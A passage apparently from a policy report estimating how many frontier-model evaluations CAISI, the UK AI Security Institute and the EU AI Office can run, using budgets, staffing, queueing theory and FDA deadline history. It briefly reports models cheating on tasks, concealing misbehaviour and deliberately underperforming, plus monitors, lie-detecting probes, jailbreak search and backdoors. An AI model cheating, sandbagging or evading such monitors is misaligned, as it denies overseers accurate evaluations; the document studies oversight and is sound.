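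But these tests used public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and writing, not long tests of dangerous abilities. None of the models scored below 1 percent, so the safeguard was never triggered in the main experiment, though Pilditch tested it separately. The savings also depend on having many runs to cut, so a tester who can run only three attempts at a 20-hour hacking exercise would save little.

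In one setting the tool stopped after 54 runs, so at least 146 of the 200 tasks never ran. That is fine for estimating an average, but a safety tester may need to know whether the model can do the most dangerous task on the list, and that task may be one of those skipped. Testers can reduce this risk by putting the hardest tasks in a separate group.

With pass/fail scoring, optstop saves an average of 73 percent of the runs. At that rate, the $10,000 bill would fall to $2,700, and the whole review, including $40,000 of staff time, would cost about 15 percent less. The time saved may be worth more than the money, because a team with three working days could use it to read transcripts.

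### What AI tools save in staff time

AI tools help most with reading transcripts. If an evaluation produced 1,000 transcripts of 30 pages each, and a person read a page in two minutes, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or 125 working days, which is two and a half times the length of the 50-day review assumed above. CAISI found it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating, so it built a system in which language models did the first search. CAISI's later post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, describes such tools as a way for evaluators to detect more measurement problems. AISI has published its own tools, including Inspect Scout. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, also from AISI, gives a step-by-step procedure for using it.

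People still check what the tools find. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14. They had to read only 7 percent of the runs, though nearly half the alarms were false. The monitor had caught 95 percent of known cases of cheating by other models, so it probably missed little cheating of the kinds already known. A similar monitor searched a smaller set of runs for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It flagged seven, all false alarms.

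Coding models can also draft new tasks and the programs that score them. A person still needs to check that each task is solvable and measures the right thing, as METR's seven faulty tasks show.

The overall gain is limited by the steps that people still do, however fast these tools become. The table shows the 50 staff days divided among the steps, with AI making three of the steps ten times faster. All the figures are assumptions.

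| Step | Staff days without AI tools | Staff days with AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access agreement and secure set-up | 6 | 6 |
| Choosing and drafting tests | 8 | 0.8 |
| Getting the model's best performance | 8 | 8 |
| Running the tests | 4 | 0.4 |
| Reading transcripts | 12 | 1.2 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 6 |
| Write-up and the developer's check | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 28.4 |

Making the three automated steps ten times faster makes the whole review only about 1.8 times faster (50 ÷ 28.4). Even if those steps took no time at all, 26 days would remain, and the review would be only 1.9 times faster. In general, if AI tools can take over a share p of the work, the review can become at most 1 ÷ (1 − p) times faster. To make reviews five times faster, the tools would have to take over at least 80 percent of the work.

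AI may shorten evaluations. AISI has already used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, which is part of secure set-up, and AI could presumably draft much of the report. But some of the delay is unrelated to the testers' workload. METR waited five days for OpenAI to answer its most critical questions, and reading transcripts faster would not have shortened the wait.

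The table probably also overstates how many days AI tools save. Testers never had the 125 days needed to read every transcript, so they read a sample. If they now use AI to search all the transcripts, the review becomes more thorough but may take as long as before.

### When data or compute can replace access

Outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Developers have reasons to limit what they share, such as protecting trade secrets. If more data or compute could make up for poor access, testers and developers could negotiate a trade-off.

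In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured when this works and found that it depends on the task. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied the probes' access, data and compute. Access ranged from a model's final output alone to the activity of its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data was the number of queries. Compute was the size of the probe, not a token budget like AISI's.

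The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for the probes to audit. With reasonably large probes, more data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, larger probes by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from access makes sense because the difference in treatment is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

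In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Probes that used only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. Access to the model's raw score and hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7.

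The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, the results were:

| What the probe could use | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and fully made up for it in one of the four models, Mistral. Access to further layers added very little on average.

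The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often lowered it slightly. A government tester would usually face this harder case, since it can't know in advance how a new model might deceive it.

The study did not cover dangerous capabilities, and its first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, but it offers a plausible guide. A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack shows in its behavior, as in the first task, so more runs and larger token budgets should help a great deal. Checking whether a model is hiding an ability is more like the third task, so even limited access to its internal workings could help more than thousands of extra runs. Neither approach helps much if the tester has only the public version and the model refuses every request.

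Some questions need more access than traditional pre-release tests provide. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so easy to see. If future models show fewer of them, METR will want to know whether the models have improved or just learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to establish in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

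## How many evaluations a testing body can run in a year

With the roughly $15 million it had for fiscal 2026, CAISI could probably complete about 15 reviews a year if each took 20 person-weeks (the equivalent of one person working for 20 weeks). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. That budget would pay for almost 88 such reviews. If each review took 100 person-weeks, the totals would fall to 3 and 17.

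### The capacity formula

For an AI testing body, the throughput formula given earlier has three terms, and the smallest is the number of reviews it can complete in a year:

1. staff time available ÷ staff time per review
2. compute budget ÷ compute cost per review
3. access windows that developers grant

An access window is a period in which the testers can use a model, and each review needs at least one.

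Staff time per review is the most uncertain of these inputs, so the estimates below assume four different values: 10, 20, 50 and 100 person-weeks. Ten person-weeks equals the 50 staff days assumed earlier for a fairly thorough review. A review might take 20 if it also brought in biologists and chemists, or repeated the tests on a version without safeguards. Fifty person-weeks is about 12 people working for four weeks, and 100 is 25 people working for the same time. Four weeks matches the 20 business days in the European code of practice.

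### Budgets and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP's figure of $15 million also includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so CAISI may now have less money than it did in the spring. Its funding comes from the government rather than from fees on developers, so testing more models in a year doesn't bring in money to hire more staff.

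The president requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027 according to IFP, or $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The higher figure probably includes an inflation adjustment that the lower one leaves out, since NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16.1 million for new AI work and $0.9 million for inflation. The request expands only the AI programme and would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

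Congress may not agree to the increase. A House bill would set CAISI's funding at $20 million, the most the chamber's spending committee allows, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its two drafters, has said CAISI probably needs close to that amount every year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

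The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. That is almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, and about eight times according to ABC News. Both are roughly right, but they differ because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding and ABC News doesn't.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100, but that probably refers only to technical staff.

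The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. But the Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and testing models is only one of them.

The Office also pays contractors. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* puts the lots for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control at €1.8 million each, and the lot for cyberattacks at €2 million. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists contractors' tasks that include building tests only the Commission can see and carrying out complex evaluations on demand.

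These contracts add specialist knowledge but not many testers. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which lasts three years and involves five other organisations, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The lot is worth €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year, which would pay for about two people at the American staff costs that IFP uses.

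### IFP's cost model

IFP listed the tasks that the administration had given CAISI and estimated the staff needed for each. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including AISI. It then estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI.

The "limited" version would cost $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request. It could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking whether they assist with weapons and cyberattacks, produce Chinese propaganda, or contain backdoors (hidden flaws that someone can trigger later). It would have little capacity for work with industry or other governments.

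The "equipped" version, at $84 million, would carry out all the tasks. IFP assumes that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year. This is the $195,200 salary at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. Dividing IFP's staff costs by $350,000 gives the number of posts:

| Work of the equipped CAISI | Staff cost | Posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
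| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

These four lines add up to $52 million. The other $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overhead, outside contracts and compute. IFP sets overhead at 10 percent of salaries. It sets contracts at 10 percent and compute at 8 percent of staff costs including that overhead.

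IFP's cost estimates seem realistic compared with NIST's own budget request. With IFP's percentages for overhead, contracts and compute included, each post costs $454,000 (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). NIST requested $16.1 million for 34 new AI positions, or about $472,000 each. IFP has a reason to estimate high because it wants Congress to give CAISI more money, but its total is also slightly below what Britain already spends on AISI.

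The $13.7 million for monitoring and running evaluations pays for 39 people. Assuming each works 45 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and training:

39 people × 45 weeks = 1,755 person-weeks

That is enough for almost 88 reviews of 20 person-weeks, or for 17 reviews of 100 person-weeks with half of another.

The calculation is generous because it assumes all 39 people review models all year. IFP also wants this group to study how other countries use AI, help direct intelligence collection, and analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks. If they spent half their time on that other work, they could complete 43 reviews that take 20 person-weeks each, or 8 that take 100.

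IFP expects the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards to have time for other work later, since finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". If 35 of them moved to running evaluations, capacity would rise to 166 reviews a year, at 20 person-weeks each. But expecting tests to last that long seems optimistic for cyber tests, which are quickly becoming too easy for models, so many of the 70 would probably have to keep writing harder ones.

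### Compute and access

If CAISI had an $84 million budget split by IFP's percentages, it would have about $5.7 million a year for compute. A review needs about $20,000 of compute to make 1,000 attempts at hard hacking tasks on each of two versions of a model. The compute budget would therefore cover about 285 reviews a year, far more than the staff could complete.

With very large token budgets, compute limits the number of reviews more than staff time does. If each attempt used 1.25 billion tokens, compute for one review would cost the $1.5 million estimated earlier, and CAISI could afford only three reviews a year. For reviews that take 20 person-weeks, compute becomes the tighter limit at about $65,000 per review ($5.7 million ÷ 88). In practice the threshold would be lower, because the people developing tests need compute too.

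AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. These help it test open-weight models, which it can run itself. A closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so testers need the developer to give or sell them tokens.

Access to models could limit CAISI's testing well before compute does. The middle arrival rate includes about 30 American flagship models a year. An assumed four of those are from Meta, which had no agreement with CAISI in May 2026. CAISI could therefore test about 26 models before release if the other developers offered it every one.

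With $84 million, CAISI would have enough staff for 87 reviews of 20 person-weeks each, but enough access for only 26 before release. It could use the remaining staff time to review models that are already public, including Chinese ones, or spend about 67 person-weeks on each of the 26 reviews. With $15 million, CAISI has enough staff for only 15 reviews of 20 person-weeks, so staff would be the tighter limit.

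AISI needs the consent of largely the same developers. The EU AI Office can demand access and fine a developer that refuses, but it needs grounds to start an evaluation. According to Lawfare, the Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert about systemic risks. The number of evaluations it can open will depend on how often either condition is met.

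### Estimates for the three bodies

The next table applies the staff part of the formula to each body. For CAISI, it assumes that the centre spends 16 percent of its budget on staff for monitoring and running evaluations, as in IFP's $84 million version. For the other two, it assumes that a quarter of AISI's 100 technical employees and a quarter of the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit do this work. That is also IFP's proportion, since 39 of the 148 posts in its four lines are for this work. The last four columns show completed reviews a year.

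| Body | People on reviews | Person-weeks a year | At 10 person-weeks | At 20 | At 50 | At 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI with $10 million | 5 | 225 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| CAISI with $15 million | 7 | 315 | 31 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| CAISI with $27 million | 13 | 585 | 58 | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| CAISI with $84 million | 39 | 1,755 | 175 | 87 | 35 | 17 |
| AISI | 25 | 1,125 | 112 | 56 | 22 | 11 |
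| EU AI Office | 10 | 450 | 45 | 22 | 9 | 4 |

CAISI's figures may be too low. It leads a taskforce on national security risks with members from the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to slides NIST (2026) presented in March. Experts from those agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations without being on its payroll. The AI Office's figures may be too high, because its safety unit also has to supervise developers and enforce the law.

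### What the bodies have completed so far

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 24 a year if the count began when it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of testing up to that month, so AISI averaged about 15 models a year. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to calculate a yearly rate.

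CAISI's rate looks higher than AISI's, but CAISI counts evaluations, while AISI counts models. If AISI tests one model for cyber skills, help with biology and weak safeguards, it adds one to its total. The same model could add several to CAISI's. NIST uses "evaluation" for tests before release, assessments after release and possibly other research with developers.

CAISI's evaluations also vary in depth. NIST's March slides list four kinds: automated tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics; "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models; tests of how well AI agents resist attacks; and national security evaluations. The automated tests may need little staff time. The national security evaluations probably take much longer, since CAISI coordinates them with other agencies.

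Neither total shows how many models the institutes tested before release. Adding the totals would count at least one model twice, because the two institutes tested it jointly.

A newer total for CAISI is hard to work out from its publications. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The NIST website lists later CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but both are Chinese models that were already public.

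Dividing the staffing estimates by these rates gives a rough idea of how thorough each evaluation could be. With $15 million, CAISI would have had about 13 person-weeks for each of its 24 evaluations a year. AISI would have had 75 for each of its 15 models. Different ways of counting could explain much of the gap, but AISI may also examine models more closely. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

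AISI also does a lot of other work. In 2025 it ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, worked with Anthropic to study how corrupted training data can create backdoors, and held exercises with national security officials. Spending 20 person-weeks on each of 15 models would take only 7 percent of its technical staff's time.

### How capacity compares with arrivals

Dividing each body's person-weeks by each of the three arrival rates given earlier shows how much staff time it could spend on each model if it reviewed all of them.

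| Person-weeks per arrival | 15 a year | 70 a year | 280 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI with $15 million | 21 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| CAISI with $84 million | 117 | 25 | 6.3 |
| AISI | 75 | 16 | 4.0 |
| EU AI Office | 30 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Even with a $15 million budget, CAISI could spend 21 person-weeks on each model if only 15 a year needed review. If 280 needed review, it would have about one person-week for each, enough to run automated tests and look at some of the results. With an $84 million budget, it could spend 25 person-weeks on every flagship model from the main American and Chinese developers, but not on every variant and update.

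CAISI could currently spend more time on each model if it reviewed only the 30 or so American flagships, but it would then have no reviewers left for Chinese models. With $15 million, it would have about 10 person-weeks for each flagship, which matches the fairly thorough review assumed earlier. With $10 million, it would have 7.5 person-weeks for each.

CAISI, AISI and the AI Office could also divide the models among themselves. With CAISI's budget at $15 million, the three have 1,890 person-weeks in total, slightly more than CAISI alone would have with $84 million. At the middle rate, that is 27 person-weeks per model. But each government would have to trust the others' results, and developers would have to give all three bodies access.

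Reviews may also get longer as models improve. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods for bypassing a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. In spring 2026, they took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Another 40-fold increase would make that 240 hours, or six person-weeks for this one part of a review.

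### Why hiring takes longer than funding

Government pay is far below what AI companies offer. In December 2025 CAISI advertised for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. AISI pays everyone except senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $195,000. Recent AI Office postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Low pay shrinks the pool of good recruits, though AISI has hired people who turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

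Citizenship rules further shrink the pool of people that testing bodies can hire. The CAISI job was open only to US citizens, and the AI Office hires only EU citizens. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, which may partly explain why it grew faster. Staff who work on classified tests also need security clearances, which can take months.

The AI Office has struggled to fill posts it already had permission to fill. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had just over 140, so it seems to have missed that target by a wide margin. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two staff left for AISI in 2025.

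In July 2026 the AI Office invited applications for about 40 more jobs during 2027, subject to the budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists jobs for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technical specialists. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years.

Bringing in outsiders is faster, but governments draw on the same small group of specialists. SecureBio develops biological evaluations for both CAISI and the AI Office (SecureBio, 2026). If both doubled their contracts at once, SecureBio would have to hire from the same group they do. CAISI could also borrow staff from other agencies, but IFP thinks such stopgaps wouldn't be enough even for its limited version.

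CAISI also has trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. $15 million pays for 33 people at about $454,000 per post, so those three would be almost a tenth of the staff.

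Staff departures can delay a testing body's growth by years. Suppose CAISI received $84 million and tried to expand from 7 reviewers to 39. If it hired 12 a year and lost 15 percent of its existing reviewers each year, it would reach 39 in the fourth year. If it lost 30 percent a year, it would take ten years.

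## What queues and deadlines do to a review

A testing body with enough staff for 17 reviews a year will fall far behind if 16 or 17 models arrive each year, because models arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet month for a busy one. Yearly totals therefore understate the capacity the body needs. How much they understate it depends on what happens to a model that arrives when all the reviewers are busy. The model can wait, be released without a review, or get a shorter one.

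### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Suppose a body has two review teams, and each takes six weeks on average to review a model. CAISI could afford roughly this with $15 million, since its seven reviewers would form two teams of three or four and spend about 21 person-weeks on each model. Working all year, the two teams could complete 17.3 reviews (2 × 52 ÷ 6).

Utilisation, or u, is the share of this capacity that arriving models would take up. With 15 models a year it is 87 percent (15 ÷ 17.3). Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait if models arrive at random times and review times vary a lot. (Technically, both the gaps between arrivals and the review times follow exponential distributions.)

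A new model has to wait only if both teams are busy, and the chance of that is 2u² ÷ (1 + u). If they are busy, the average wait is S ÷ (2 × (1 − u)), where S is the mean review time. Multiplying the two gives:

mean wait = S × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

With 15 models a year, there is an 80 percent chance that both teams are busy. Models that have to wait do so for an average of 22 weeks. The average wait across all models, including those that don't wait, is about 18 weeks.

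The average number of models waiting equals the number that arrive each week times the average wait in weeks. This is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. It holds for almost any stable queue, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

| Models a year | Utilisation | Mean wait before the review starts | Models waiting, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 58% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
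| 15 | 87% | 18 weeks | 5 |
| 16.5 | 95% | 58 weeks | 18 |

Going from 10 models a year to 15 increases the work by half and makes the wait six times longer. Adding another 10 percent then triples the wait. At 17.3 models a year, the formula gives an infinite wait because the teams never have spare time to work off a backlog.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly six weeks, the 18-week wait would fall to about nine. If holidays cut the teams' working year to 45 weeks, they could complete only 15 reviews a year, and with 15 arrivals the queue would keep growing. The waits are also long-run averages, and a body that started with an empty queue would take years to reach the longer ones.

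### Clusters, spare staff and shared queues

AI releases are probably even more uneven than random arrivals, since developers respond to one another and to the calendar. Clustering would lengthen the wait even if the teams had the same amount of work over the year. If the same 15 models a year always arrived in pairs, the average wait would rise from 18 weeks to 28. If they always arrived in groups of five, as in early September 2026, it would rise to 61 weeks.

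Spare capacity shortens waits far more than proportionally. If 15 models arrive a year, a third team would increase staff by 50 percent and cut the wait from 18 weeks to about a week and a half. A manager who looked only at yearly totals might never ask for that team, because two teams can in theory complete 17 reviews a year.

Sharing one queue between teams also shortens waits without adding staff. Suppose one team reviewed only OpenAI's models and the other only Anthropic's, with 7.5 models a year arriving for each. The average wait would be 39 weeks, because one team would sometimes sit idle while models queued for the other. A single queue for both teams would bring the average back to 18 weeks. If two such bodies, say in Washington and London, shared one queue of 30 models a year among four teams, the average would fall to 8 weeks.

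But pooling works only if any team can take any model. A cyber specialist can't replace a biologist, and a team without security clearances can't run classified tests. Two countries can also share a queue only if developers give both governments access, and American developers nearly stopped giving AISI access in September.

### Releasing models that no team can take

Few developers would agree to wait 18 weeks. Users switch models so quickly that a model held back that long could be out of date at launch. Under a voluntary system, a developer that finds both teams busy can release its model without waiting for a review.

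The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics of this case for telephone exchanges, where a caller who found every line busy gave up. His loss formula uses the average amount of work that arrives, a, measured in teams. Here a is 1.73, because 15 models a year need six weeks each (15 × 6 ÷ 52). With two teams:

share released without review = (a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2) ≈ 35 percent

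So about five of the 15 models would go out unreviewed. The teams would be busy only about 56 percent of the time, because they couldn't use quiet weeks to do pre-release reviews of models that had already shipped. An official who saw reviewers idle for almost half the year might wrongly conclude that the body had too many staff.

This result is more robust than the waiting times because Erlang's formula depends only on the average review time, not on how much review times vary. The formula still assumes that models arrive at random, and more would go unreviewed if they arrived in clusters. A third team would cut the unreviewed share from 35 to 17 percent, but each team would then be busy less than half the time.

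### Fitting the review to 30 days

Testers can avoid both delays and unreviewed models by doing less work on each model. This is probably what usually happens now. Developers report short testing periods, which suggests that reviewers fit their work to the launch date.

A shallow review is harder for outsiders to notice than a queue or a missed model. The testing body can still report that it evaluated every model, and readers can't tell how far to trust the results unless it also publishes how much staff time it spent and which tests it skipped.

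Executive Order 14409 provides 30 days of access, or 4.3 weeks, so a six-week review doesn't fit even if a team is free on the first day. One team from the example can do 15 person-weeks of work in 30 days, but the full review takes 21. The table shows the three outcomes for reviews of this length. The number of covered models is unknown because the threshold is classified. The columns therefore use 15 models a year and roughly 30 a year, the number of American flagships in the middle arrival rate.

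| What happens when models overlap | 15 models a year | 30 models a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model waits for a free team, then gets a 30-day review | Average wait of about 10 days | Queue grows without limit |
| A model ships unreviewed if both teams are busy | 25% unreviewed | 47% unreviewed |
| All seven reviewers divide their time among the models present | 17 person-weeks per model | 11 person-weeks per model |

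The last row is an average, and each model would get less time if several arrived together. If five did, seven reviewers would have 30 person-weeks to divide between the models, or 30 staff days for each. Access, secure set-up, the report and the developer's check would still take the 12 staff days assumed earlier, because that work doesn't shrink with the review. That leaves 18 days for testing, compared with 93 in the full review. Total staff time falls by 71 percent and testing time by 81 percent.

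Before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested in *Kicking the Tires* that developers voluntarily give CAISI even less time, two or three weeks with a model before general release. They argued that companies would accept a fixed window because the alternatives, such as mandatory review or blame for a cyberattack, were worse. They may well be right, but two weeks would give one team only seven person-weeks, a third of what the full review takes.

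The 90 days in an earlier draft of the order would have left almost seven weeks for a model to wait for a team, after allowing six weeks for the review. With 15 models a year, about 16 percent would run out of time before a team was free, compared with the 35 percent that ship unreviewed when no model waits.

### OpenAI's proposed review clock

A review clock is a fixed period after which a developer may release its model even if the review is unfinished. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one for the United States. Once CAISI has enough expertise and staff, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel,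 or other constraints", the developer could release without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critical markup of the proposal on June 18, 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would be more like advice than a barrier to release. She mainly objects that the deadline "binds least when capacity is thinnest". An overloaded regulator would normally slow releases down, but under this rule it would let them through. Khan proposes either funding CAISI to keep up with releases or changing what happens when it misses a deadline, for example by giving it a limited extension.

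The two-team example supports her point. The deadline hardly matters when few models arrive, because CAISI reviews nearly all of them, but when many arrive, those it has no time for are released without review. An extension would help by letting a model wait for a team instead of shipping at once. With 15 models a year, allowing a wait of up to four weeks would cut the unreviewed share from 35 to 22 percent. But if 30 models a year arrived for six-week reviews, two teams could review at most 17 of them a year, however long the extension.

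OpenAI's proposal includes some protection against overload. The requirement would cover only the most capable systems, with clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and Congress would fund CAISI first. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer with government customers might therefore still want CAISI to finish its evaluation, even if the model had shipped after CAISI missed its deadline.

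The proposal doesn't say what would happen if the developer caused the delay. In a 30-day review, a few delays like METR's five-day wait for answers from OpenAI would use up much of the time. American export-licensing rules stop the clock while officials wait for an applicant to reply, and a law on AI testing could do the same.

### What deadlines did to drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since the 1990s. Before then, drug companies and patient groups complained that it was too slow. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers. In exchange, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for nine out of ten drugs. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs. Congress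 cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997.

The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though fees from drug companies paid for only part of that growth. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Similar fees on AI developers would let CAISI's budget grow with the number of models.

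The fees also gave the FDA a reason to meet its deadlines. If it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff. Such a penalty encourages speed, but if an agency is late because it has too few reviewers, the penalty could leave it with even fewer.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug's chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight, it had fallen to a twelfth of its month-six level. Before the deadlines, the chance was lower in month six than in month four or month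 eight. When Congress changed the standard deadline from 12 months to ten, the surge in approvals moved to month ten, which is good evidence that the deadline caused it.

There is much more disagreement about whether those decisions were worse. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that the study contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the FDA's records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

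He then corrected the data and added more recent cases. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the new results for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. The figure for 226 other drugs was 5 percent. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent, so the relative gap narrowed.

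Those percentages are based on only about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 among the rest, so a few errors in the approval dates could change the result substantially. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rate near the deadline would be about twice the rate elsewhere, instead of three times.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm arises because officials under time pressure at the end of a review give too little attention to the label and to plans for managing risks.

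Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two of them had signed the FDA's 2008 reply. They argue that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link) and that its data still contained clear errors. After correcting for both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. One plausible confounder is how hard a drug is to judge. If reviewers approve the easy drugs early, those left near the deadline will tend to be the doubtful ones, which might cause more problems even after an unhurried review.

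Research on informal deadlines partly avoids that problem, because the end of the year has nothing to do with how long a drug has been under review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20 percent of drug approvals come in December, compared with the 8 percent an even spread would give. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects. The pattern fits what they call "desk-clearing", in which officials rush to meet internal targets. A Cato Institute brief on the same research, also titled *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, describes two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly, or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for another review before final approval.

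For AI testing, the evidence that decisions cluster around deadlines matters more than any exact estimate of the harm to patients. Testers finish by reading transcripts, judging what they mean and writing the report, so those are the steps a deadline would rush.

The FDA also has a protection that CAISI lacks. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the review is finished. Reviewers with serious doubts can run late, and the company bears much of the burden of the delay. Under OpenAI's proposal, a model would go on the market if CAISI missed its deadline.

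### The backlog in export licences

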